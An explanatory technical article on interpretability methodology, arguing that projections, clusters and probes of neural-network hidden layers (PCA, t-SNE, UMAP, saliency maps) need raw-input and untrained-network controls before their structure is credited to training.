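# Raw inputs as a control for visualisations of learned representations

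## Hidden layers, projections and clusters

When researchers project a trained network's hidden-layer activations onto a plane or sort them into clusters, they often find groups that match human categories, such as digits, speech sounds or kinds of animal. An input control repeats the same projection or clustering on the raw inputs. If the same groups appear there, finding them in the activations is not by itself a reason to credit them to training.

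### Activations as vectors

A neural network is a function built from layers. Its raw input for an image is the brightness of every pixel. The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Laying the rows of pixels end to end turns an image into a list of 784 numbers, which is a vector, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions.

Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice replaces negative values with zero. For neuron $j$ in layer $l$,

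$$a^{(l)}_j = \max\Big(0,\; b^{(l)}_j + \sum_k w^{(l)}_{jk}\, a^{(l-1)}_k\Big),$$

where training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constants $b$. The outputs of all the neurons in a layer, for one image, are that layer's activations, and they form a vector too. In one MNIST network that Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied, each of the four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) has 1,000 neurons. Every digit therefore has four vectors of 1,000 numbers in addition to its 784 pixels. The formula also works for the first hidden layer if $a^{(0)}$ stands for the raw input, and in that sense the pixels are layer zero.

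If you run a few thousand images through a trained network and keep the activations of one layer, you get a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. This table is the layer's learned representation. The pixels form the same kind of table, with one column per pixel, so any method that works on the first table also works on the second.

Christopher Olah described layers in this way in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), using networks small enough to draw. His first example has two curves on a plane, and the network must say which curve a point came from. With no hidden layer it can only divide the plane with a straight line, and no straight line does the job. A hidden layer bends the plane until one does. Olah called the unbent plane the "raw" representation, and his follow-up essay, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), treats the activations of every layer as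 a version of the data. The earlier essay also has a small theorem on how much of the data's arrangement survives the bending. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs, an invertible weight matrix and the smooth function tanh in place of the cut-off at zero, it stretches and squeezes the space but never cuts or folds it. (Layers with the cut-off at zero fall outside the theorem.)

A representation with 1,000 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so researchers project it onto a low-dimensional map. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Raghu and Schmidt, 2020) recommends dimension reduction and clustering as a first step in exploring any scientific data set, including hidden representations. The maps can show structure that accuracy scores miss. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) maps successive layers of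 a network that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes. Up to layer 49, the pictures of bags fell into two widely separated groups, one of bags with a handle standing clear of the body and the other a mixture of clutches and satchels. By around layer 163, the two groups had apparently merged. No accuracy score would have revealed this, because the training objective doesn't reward telling two kinds of bag apart. But the maps start at layer 17, so they don't show whether the two kinds of bag were already separate in the raw pixels.

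### Principal component analysis

A projection is a map from many dimensions down to two or three, and principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest in common use. First subtract from each column of the table its average, which gives a centred table $\tilde X$. Then look for the direction along which the points spread out most, that is, the vector $\theta$ of length one that maximises

$$\theta^\top \tilde X^\top \tilde X\, \theta .$$

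The second component is the best such direction at right angles to the first. Each point's coordinates on the plot are its positions along these two directions.

For MNIST pixels, a direction is a list of 784 weights, one per pixel, so it can be viewed as an image. In Olah's *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), the first principal component places ones on one side and zeros on the other because the two digits have ink in different places. Most of the remaining digits overlap, and Olah concluded that linear projections were inadequate for the data. Hoyt and Owen point out that PCA still has practical advantages, since the same data always give the same plot and new points can be added to an existing plot without changing it.

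### t-SNE

PCA mainly keeps dissimilar points far apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) write in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that keeping similar points close together is usually more important for data that lie on a curved surface in a high-dimensional space. Their method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), tries to preserve neighbourhoods rather than long distances.

It begins by turning distances into probabilities. Suppose that point $x_i$ picks one other point as its neighbour, with chances that fall off along a Gaussian bell curve centred on $x_i$. The chance of picking $x_j$ is

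$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user does not set it directly but chooses a perplexity, defined as

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i} .$$

Perplexity acts as an effective count of neighbours. It would be exactly 30 if $x_i$ were equally likely to pick any of 30 points and could not pick any others. For each point, the algorithm searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity. This width is smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones. Perplexity is typically set between 5 and 50.

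The method then combines the two values for each pair of points into one, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points. This guarantees that even an outlier has some influence on the map.

On the plane each $x_i$ has a counterpart $y_i$, and here the method uses a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}} .$$

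The switch is needed because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, while on a plane only three can. The space available at a moderate distance from a point also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. If the plane used a Gaussian as well, the many points at moderate distances would be crushed together in the middle, leaving no gaps between clusters. The t-distribution has a heavier tail, so it falls off much more slowly. Ignoring the denominators, a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.8 on the Gaussian curve $\exp(-d^2)$ and 1 on the heavy-tailed curve, while a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to distances of about 2.1 and 10. The t-distribution therefore keeps close pairs close while moving moderately unlike pairs far apart.

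What remains is to shift the points $y_i$ until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as they can. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

The points start in a tiny random cloud and move step by step to lower $C$. They move as if a spring joined every pair, pulling when the two are too far apart on the map and pushing when they are too close. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps and multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by four for the first 50. This encourages natural clusters to tighten, which leaves empty space for them to move through.

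Because $p_{ij}$ weights each term, the objective penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing unrelated points side by side. The axes and units of the finished map have no meaning. *Visualizing Representations* says that only which points are close together is really meaningful. Even that depends partly on the random starting positions. In one map in *Visualizing MNIST*, the zeros form two clusters because a cluster of sixes got stuck between them.

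### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from topology, but the computation amounts to building a weighted graph and then drawing it.

For every point $x_i$ the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k$ chosen by the user. It notes the distance $\rho_i$ to the nearest of them and gives each neighbour $x_j$ a weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

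choosing $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, however far away it is. With $k = 15$ the weights sum to about 3.9. As in t-SNE, then, each point has its own yardstick for distance. The two weights of a pair combine into $v_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$, the probability that at least one of two independent links exists.

The drawing usually starts from a layout computed from the graph itself, not from a random cloud. The algorithm then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly sampled points apart, so as to lower the cross-entropy

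$$\sum_{i,j}\left[v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{u_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-u_{ij}}\right], \qquad u_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}} .$$

With $a = b = 1$, the curve $u_{ij}$ is the numerator of t-SNE's $q_{ij}$. The second half of the sum penalises non-neighbouring points that land close together, whereas t-SNE's cost has no separate term for this. The min-dist setting fixes $a$ and $b$ and so controls how tightly points may pack. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. The choice of $k$ matters more. Large values bring out the broad shape, while small values bring out fine detail but can make random noise in the sample look like structure.

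### Clusters, probes and similarity matrices

Some analyses use clustering or factorisation instead of a map. K-means clustering places $k$ centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. It returns $k$ groups even if the data contain none. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table $X$ with no negative entries as a product $WH$ of two smaller tables, also without negative entries. The rows of $H$ are parts, and each row of $W$ lists how much of each part goes into one input. The parts can't cancel each other, so a digit has to be approximated as a sum of pieces, perhaps strokes. Pixel brightnesses and activations cut off at zero are never negative, so the factorisation suits both.

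These methods ignore labels, apart from colouring the result afterwards. A linear probe uses them. It is a linear model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a layer's activations, or from the raw inputs, while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea. For digits, the probe gives class $c$ the probability

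$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\exp(v_c\cdot a + b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(v_{c'}\cdot a + b_{c'})},$$

and its accuracy on fresh images measures how well flat boundaries separate the digits in that layer. In their experiments this separability rose steadily with depth. Nothing in the formula requires $a$ to come from a hidden layer; put the 784 pixels in its place and it becomes a probe of layer zero.

*Visualizing Representations* describes a space by a table of distances, equivalent to a similarity matrix, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$. For 500 images the table is 500 by 500, whether the space has 784 dimensions or 1,000, so pixels can be compared with a hidden layer cell by cell. Swapping two neurons or rotating the whole space leaves the table unchanged. The contrasts in pixel space can be weaker than one might expect. *Visualizing MNIST* gives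 a distance of 4.53 between two similar digit images and 12.0 between two very different ones.

### What the pixels already show

Weak contrasts in the raw inputs can be enough for t-SNE to produce clear clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested it on 6,000 randomly chosen MNIST images, without using a neural network. They used PCA to reduce each image's 784 pixel values to 30 dimensions, set the perplexity to 40, and used the labels only to colour the points on the finished map. They described the separation between the ten digits as "almost perfect", and many of the points in the wrong cluster were distorted digits that are hard to identify.

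The choice of projection strongly affects how separate the digits look. Sammon mapping, an older method, turned the same images into a ball in which only the zeros, ones and sevens stood somewhat apart. Olah's neighbour graph of the raw digits in *Visualizing Representations* also looks tangled, but much less so after one trained layer. A reader who compared that tangled graph of pixels with a t-SNE map of a hidden layer would credit the network with separation that t-SNE had produced.

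A second experiment mapped 6,000 MNIST digits from their raw pixels, using a variant of t-SNE that takes the neighbourhoods from all 60,000 training images. Sevens with a bar through the stem formed a small cluster of their own, and the ones were ordered by slant. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest image had an error rate of 5.75% on the original pixels and 5.13% on the two-dimensional map. So the pixel distances between images were enough to tell most of these digits apart.

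The same paper also applies t-SNE to the raw pixels of COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 equally spaced angles. The map shows many of the objects as closed loops, with the views in order around each loop, and it lines up four toy cars by the direction they face. Because this structure comes from the pixels alone, similar loops in a map of a hidden layer would not be enough to show that the network had learned the concept of rotation.

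MNIST is an easy case because its makers centred and scaled the digits, so two sevens tend to have ink on the same pixels. Photographs are harder. When Hoyt and Owen mapped a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classes did not separate at all at layers 14 and 18, and groups began to form only around layer 30. How much the raw input shows depends on the data, so a researcher has to check it for each dataset.

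Suppose someone trains a network on MNIST, and a projection of its last hidden layer shows ten clean clusters, one per digit. Van der Maaten and Hinton got nearly the same clusters in 2008 from pixels alone, so the clusters by themselves prove little about what the network learned. A researcher needs to compare the hidden layer with the raw data to find structure that was not already in the pixels.

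## Why a readable picture of a hidden layer may show nothing the network learned

Ten clean clusters on a map of a hidden layer could come from the pixels, the network's architecture, or training. The map can look the same in each case, so finding the source of the clusters takes further measurements.

### Inherited, architectural and learned structure

Structure here means groups or similarities among inputs, such as clusters on a map or blocks of close pairs in a similarity matrix. *Inherited structure* is structure in a layer that is already present in the raw inputs. For example, van der Maaten and Hinton's cluster of barred sevens came from pixels alone, so if it also appeared in a hidden layer, it would be inherited. An input control detects inherited structure.

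*Architectural structure* appears when inputs pass through the architecture with random weights. For example, no straight line on the plane separates the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), where exactly one number is 1, from (0,0) and (1,1). But if all four points pass through a wide, untrained hidden layer with random weights and constants, a flat boundary in the new space will almost certainly separate the two groups. An input control doesn't detect this structure, because the raw inputs don't have it, but an untrained-network control does.

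*Learned structure* is structure that appears only after training. No single control is enough to identify it, so a researcher infers it when a trained layer shows groups that are missing from both the raw inputs and the untrained network.

| Raw inputs | Untrained network | Trained network | Kind of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| groups | groups | groups | inherited |
| no groups | groups | groups | architectural |
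| no groups | no groups | groups | learned |
| groups | no groups | groups | inherited, but training preserved what random layers lose |

Real results are usually a matter of degree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a linear probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Applied to the vectors that enter the first layer, the probe already explained about 45% of the variation. Random weights in the layers above lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore there before the first layer did anything. (The vectors at the entrance came out of training themselves, so they are not raw inputs in the strict sense. The experiment shows what the later layers added.)

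*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used both controls to find out why different networks represent images alike. It compared 162 trained models with the image pixels and with untrained versions of 79 architectures. If the shared structure were just the strongest patterns in the images, the pixels should have scored about as high as a trained model. The untrained networks shared some structure with one another, but it differed strongly from what the trained models shared.

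### A definition of "trivial"

A picture of a hidden layer is trivial if it would have looked much the same had the network learned nothing.

A network that has learned nothing can mean one with the same architecture and random weights (the untrained-network control) or a layer that passes its input along unchanged (the input control). If either control gives much the same picture as the trained network, the picture is not evidence that the network learned anything. The researcher should decide how to measure this similarity before looking at the pictures, for example by comparing the share of images whose nearest neighbour in each picture has the same label.

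The clusters in a trivial picture do exist in the activations, and anyone who repeats the analysis will find them, but they are not evidence of learning.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* *a "World Model"?*, give a formal version for probes. Let $f_1$ be the part of the network that turns an input $x$ into activations, and let $g$ be a simple function, for example a linear one, that reads some property of the world off those activations. The network has *learned* the property only if no equally simple function $h$ of the raw input gives the same answers, that is, only if there is no simple $h$ with

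$$h(x) = g(f_1(x)) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

For digits, if a linear probe on the pixels does as well as a linear probe on the hidden layer, the hidden-layer result doesn't show that the layer learned anything. The two probes must be equally simple for this test to work. A layer can't contain information about the digit that its input lacked (the data processing inequality), and the output of a probe on the layer, $g(f_1(x))$, is itself a function of the pixels $x$. If the pixel probe $h$ could be any function, it could always match $g(f_1(x))$, and no network would ever count as having learned anything.

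One example is word co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near one another. Word embeddings, which are vectors computed from co-occurrence counts, are known for having directions that correspond to gender or to the relation between a country and its capital. But simple linear projections of the counts perform nearly as well as the finished embeddings. A network that received these counts as input could therefore show the same directions without having learned them.

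This condition alone doesn't rule out structure that comes from the architecture. The layer of random neurons that separated the four points would meet it, because no linear function of the inputs can separate them. This is one reason to run an untrained network as well.

### The argument in steps and in numbers

The case for running a control goes as follows.

1. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
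2. The hypothesis is that the network learned a category. The observation is that a map of a hidden layer shows clusters matching that category.
3. With some datasets the raw inputs produce such clusters by themselves, and with some architectures random weights produce them.
4. In those cases, the map would probably show clusters whether or not the network had learned the category.
5. So in those cases the clusters give little support to the hypothesis.

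Step 3 is an empirical claim, which the controls are meant to settle for each dataset and network. Step 4 is easier to dispute, because a network might scramble its input and lose the clusters.

The same argument fits in one line of probability. Write $L$ for "the network learned the category" and $C$ for "clusters appear". Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(L\mid C)}{P(\neg L\mid C)} \;=\; \frac{P(C\mid L)}{P(C\mid \neg L)} \;\times\; \frac{P(L)}{P(\neg L)} .$$

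The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the clusters should change your belief that the network has learned the category. Suppose you start with even odds. If clusters appear with probability 0.9 when the network has learned the category and 0.8 when it has not, the ratio is 1.125, and your belief rises from 0.50 to 1.125/2.125, or about 0.53. If the second probability is 0.1, the ratio is 9 and your belief rises to 0.90. The map is identical in both cases. Only the rate at which clusters appear without learning differs, and you can't estimate that rate from a map of the trained network alone.

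In the first case, a map without clusters would be more informative than a map with them, since it would lower belief from 0.50 to 0.33. If the network's test accuracy had already raised your belief that it had learned the digits to 0.95, seeing clusters would raise it only to about 0.955. Nearly all the support for that belief would then come from the accuracy, and the picture would mainly illustrate it.

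Untrained networks help estimate how likely a network that has learned nothing is to score as well as the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a hypothesis test. The test runs the same analysis on $B$ networks with random weights and counts those that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by $B+1$. If none of 20 untrained networks scores as well, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional 5% threshold.

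A more specific observation than "clusters appear" can also raise the ratio. Suppose fours and nines overlap on a map of the pixels but separate on a map of the hidden layer. A layer that copied its input would not have produced that change, so the change is more informative than the clusters.

### Objections to the argument

A layer can discard information, and trained layers apparently do, as with the distinction between Hoyt and Owen's two kinds of bag. So if the digit groups survive to the last layer, the network may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they say that survival shows that the input had enough information and that the network did not destroy it, but that this is largely a fact about the data. The network's contribution can be judged by passing the same input through random layers. If random layers also keep the groups, then keeping them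 took no learning. If random layers lose the groups and trained layers keep them, as in the last row of the table above, there is some evidence that training preserved them. Even then, the network did not have to find the grouping, because it was already present in the raw inputs, and a researcher can't know this without looking at them.

Another objection is that the input control may use a poor measure of distance. Suppose an image shows a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background, with white counted as 1 and black as 0. If the stroke moves sideways by one pixel, it no longer overlaps its old position, so the squared distance between the two images is 20 + 20 = 40. If it moves by ten pixels, the squared distance is still 40. Pixel distance is therefore the same for a near-copy as for a stroke on the other side of the image. An input control that relies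 on it may miss groups that slightly blurring the images would have revealed, and the researcher will then give the network too much credit.

This objection is correct, and it makes the control one-sided. Finding the clusters in the raw inputs is enough to show that the picture is trivial, but the clusters may be there even if one distance and one projection fail to reveal them. Trying several fixed distances helps. An untrained network of the right kind also helps, because many image networks pool neighbouring pixels and so tolerate small shifts even before training.

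Finally, structure inherited from the raw inputs can still matter to the network. A digit classifier, for example, presumably relies on where the ink is, which comes directly from the input. Calling a picture "trivial" describes only its value as evidence of learning. Neither a trivial picture nor a non-trivial one shows whether the network's output depends on the groups. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

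### Contained, encoded, used

Researchers often use a single map to support three claims that each need different evidence: that the data contain the category, that the layer encodes it, and that the network uses it.

The claim that the data contain the category is about the inputs, so an input control can support it without any network. A layer encodes the category if someone can read it off the activations with a map, a clustering or a probe. A picture of a hidden layer directly supports this second claim. If a layer encodes the category, the data must also contain it, because the activations are computed from the data, but training may have had nothing to do with it. The network uses the category if removing or altering that information would change the output.

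Philosophers of AI make a similar distinction. In 2023, Harding proposed three criteria for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria at length, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also sets three conditions and notes that standard probing gives evidence only for the first.

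A probe can read whether a given square is black, white or empty from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. But as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, the probe might be picking up information that the network doesn't use. For extra evidence, researchers edited the activations that the probe relies on so that they described a different board, and the network's output changed to fit.

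Probes and interventions sometimes give different results. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested many locations in networks that judge how one sentence bears on another. Interventions showed that only a few locations held a particular piece of information in a way that affected the answer, and they distinguished between locations far better than probes did. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a representation and measured the damage to the network's performance. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random to check that the damage came from losing that property in particular.

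Interventions can also miss information that a network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting either node to 0 leaves the output correct, because the other node is enough. Anyone who switched off one node at a time would therefore conclude that the network used neither. But setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that this conclusion is wrong. An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

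### From saliency maps to falsifiable claims

The best-known case of readable pictures failing a control involved saliency maps rather than projections. A saliency map marks the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. It also trained networks on shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. A map that explains what a network learned about the labels should look different when the network was trained on shuffled ones. Researchers who use probes have a related control, in which the probe must learn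 random labels.

The plain gradient, which measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they still highlighted most of the digit on the network trained with shuffled labels. Visual inspection was misleading for other methods. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, but the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

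The explanations involve both inherited and architectural structure, neither of which is learned. Integrated gradients and several similar methods roughly multiply each pixel's brightness by its gradient. On MNIST the background is zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, and the digit's shape is inherited from the input whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also studied a network with one small random filter that slides over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active, and that pattern is the same throughout an even patch but changes at an edge. The maps therefore trace edges without any training, because of the network's architecture. The researchers' comparison with an ordinary edge detector came close to an input control. The detector uses the image but not the network, and it produced pictures strikingly similar to some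 of the saliency maps.

Drawing on this episode, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable hypotheses, and that many saliency studies had no baseline for comparison. They were especially wary of attractive images, advising that "one's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness."

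Their other case study concerned single neurons. Researchers had found a neuron in a text-prediction network that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, and it became a famous example of a readable unit. In a later study, switching it off had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment, though Li and colleagues consider the evidence on this neuron unclear. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks worked about as well without such neurons, and sometimes better.

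The paper states one hypothesis in four versions. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks work is too vague to be false. "We should find such neurons" is testable but weak, because finding them doesn't show that they matter. "Removing them should lower accuracy" is a causal prediction. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy should drop and on which images, and compares that drop with the effect of removing a direction spread across many neurons.

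A map with clusters belongs to the second level because it shows only that something exists. A stronger claim about digits might have two parts, each of which could prove false. The first is that fours and nines are better separated in the trained network's last hidden layer than in the pixels or in untrained copies of the network. The second is that undoing this separation makes the network confuse them.

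Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticised the saliency tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointing out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. Saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit, and both may be right, so their similarity doesn't discredit the method. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. Similarly, an input control can't reveal much about learning if the raw inputs already fall into the categories, so a researcher does better with a dataset whose raw inputs group differently from the categories the network learns.

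*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that a useless method can get an excellent score on the randomisation test, because the test favours maps that change when the weights change, and pure noise changes completely every time. The paper also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In a separate test that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient, which had outscored it under randomisation. Neither group disputed that an explanation should depend on the network, but both objected to using one test to rank methods. The problem with noise is similar to the problem with pixel distance, since a poor measure of similarity can make almost anything look like a success.

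Later work has moved towards interventions, with partial success. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal studies come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier work, but rates their hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that a properly testable claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, effects that researchers can predict beforehand, and clear criteria for failure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that most of this research describes what a finished network computes but not why training produced it. They want researchers to study networks throughout training and from different random starting points, because a circuit found in one finished network may be missing from another.

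## Choosing the raw input and running the comparison

An input control compares a table of activations with a table of raw inputs, and the researcher has to decide how to represent those inputs. A table of photographs can hold their pixel values, pixel values rescaled so that every column has the same spread, or counts of their colours. The distances between photographs depend on this choice, and the maps may too.

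Strictly, the raw input is whatever reaches the first layer. If the training code divides every pixel by 255 and subtracts an average, the control should start from the resulting values, not from the image files. Other baselines apply a fixed transformation to these values, usually to make the groups more likely to show.

### A ladder of baselines

| Baseline | How to make it | Question it answers |
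|---|---|---|
| Unscaled data | Take the numbers that enter the network | Do the groups show without any help? |
| Standardised data | Subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation | Did a few columns with large values hide the groups? |
| PCA-reduced data | Keep the leading 30 or 50 components | Do the groups show once minor variation is gone? |
| Hand-made features | Compute edges, colour histograms or the energy in each frequency band | Would a simple fixed recipe have found the groups? |
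| Random projection | Multiply the inputs by a random matrix with one output per neuron in the layer | Does the change of width alone alter the picture? |

A distance adds up differences across features, so each feature's units affect its weight. In their review of projection methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) warn that changing one feature from metres to millimetres can strongly affect the geometry. The change multiplies that feature's contribution to a squared distance by a million. Standardising removes this problem but can give too much weight to pixels that rarely vary. Suppose a pixel near the border of an MNIST digit is white in one image out of 10,000 and black in the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.01, so its standardised value in that one image is about 100, and the square of that is about 10,000.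 In an average image, the squares of all 784 standardised pixels add up to only 784. That single pixel would therefore outweigh the whole digit, which is a good reason to run the comparison on unscaled pixels too.

Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced MNIST to 30 principal components before mapping it. De Bodt and colleagues note that this step can change the result, especially if it discards much of the variance. It also matters whether PCA prepares the data for another method or produces the plot itself. In their review's map of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, the first two components held less than 7% of the variance, compared with nearly 50% in its two single-cell datasets. A two-component PCA plot of raw inputs that shows no groups is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

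Hand-made features discard information on purpose. A colour histogram counts the pixels of each colour and ignores where they are, which may be enough to separate beaches from forests. An edge map records the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps outlines. A similar feature for sound is the energy in each frequency band, and speech recognisers have long used such filter-bank features as inputs.

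An experiment in chemistry illustrates why this rung is worth the trouble. Vladyka and Albrecht (2020), in *Unsupervised Classification of Single-Molecule Data with Autoencoders and Transfer Learning*, simulated the electric current through single DNA nucleotides. They turned each recording into a black-and-white picture and passed it through AlexNet, a network trained on photographs. An autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it, reduced AlexNet's 9,216 features to two numbers per recording. The resulting map separated all the nucleotides except C and G, whose simulated signals were very similar. PCA and an autoencoder on the raw recordings did worse. But a method designed for this kind of measurement appeared to separate the nucleotides best of all. Anyone who had compared AlexNet only with the raw recordings would have concluded that the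 problem called for a deep network. (On measurements from three real molecules, none of the methods separated all three.)

The random projection tests something different from the other rungs. If $x$ is an input and $R$ a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers with $m$ rows, the projected point is

$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,R\,x .$$

On average this leaves the squared distance between two points unchanged, with a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/m}$ for a layer of $m$ neurons. With 1,000 neurons the error is about 4.5%, so the map should look much like the map of the raw inputs. With ten neurons it is about 45%, and the map may change a lot even though nothing has been learned. Keeping every pairwise distance close to its true value takes more dimensions. For 10,000 points and an error of at most 20%, Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, put the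 requirement at 1,842 dimensions or more, which equals $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ for $n$ points and error $\varepsilon$. This is a worst-case figure, and particular datasets can need fewer dimensions. MNIST images, for example, have only 784 pixels, so 784 dimensions are enough to preserve the distances between them exactly.

A baseline is no longer raw if it uses labels or training. De Bodt and colleagues note that researchers often turn texts or images into vectors with a pretrained network, which carries the network's biases into the data. Comparing activations with such vectors compares two learned representations. Linear discriminant analysis, which picks the directions that best separate known classes, is also too strong a baseline unless it is applied to the activations too. Hand-made features are a borderline case. An edge detector written for general use is a fair baseline, but thirty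 features tuned until they separate these ten digits amount to a trained classifier.

Failing to beat a strong baseline is also weaker evidence that the network learned nothing than failing to beat a weak one. If the pixels show no groups but both the edge map and the hidden layer do, the network may well have learned to detect edges. The comparison only rules out the claim that it learned more than edge detection.

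### The choice of distance

The 20-pixel white stroke from the previous section can be read as the digit one. As before, a copy shifted one pixel to the side is at a squared distance of 40. Adding a bar of six white pixels running left from the top of the original stroke turns it into a seven. This changes only six pixels, so the squared distance is 6. By pixel distance, the one is much closer to a seven in the same place than to a copy of itself one pixel away.

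Blurring the input and using cosine distance help with different parts of the problem. Blurring replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths.

| Compared with the original one | Squared pixel distance | Squared distance after blurring | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
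| The same one, moved by one pixel | 40 | 4.4 | 1 |
| A seven in the same place | 6 | 5.1 | 0.12 |
| The same one at half brightness | 5 | 1.7 | 0 |

After blurring, the moved copy is closer than the seven. Cosine distance removes the effect of brightness but does not correct for the shift. The Wasserstein distance, another option that de Bodt and colleagues list, measures how far the ink would have to move to turn one image into the other. Per unit of ink, it is 1 for a shift of one pixel and 10 for a shift of ten, whereas pixel distance is the same for both.

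Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones doesn't help with the shift. The moved one and the seven differ from the original by exactly 1 wherever they differ, so their distances stay at 40 and 6. The half-brightness one's distance rises from 5 to 10, making it farther away than the seven. In their gene data, Chari and Pachter found that absolute differences gave a better contrast between near and far cells, although projecting to two dimensions distorted the data similarly under either measure.

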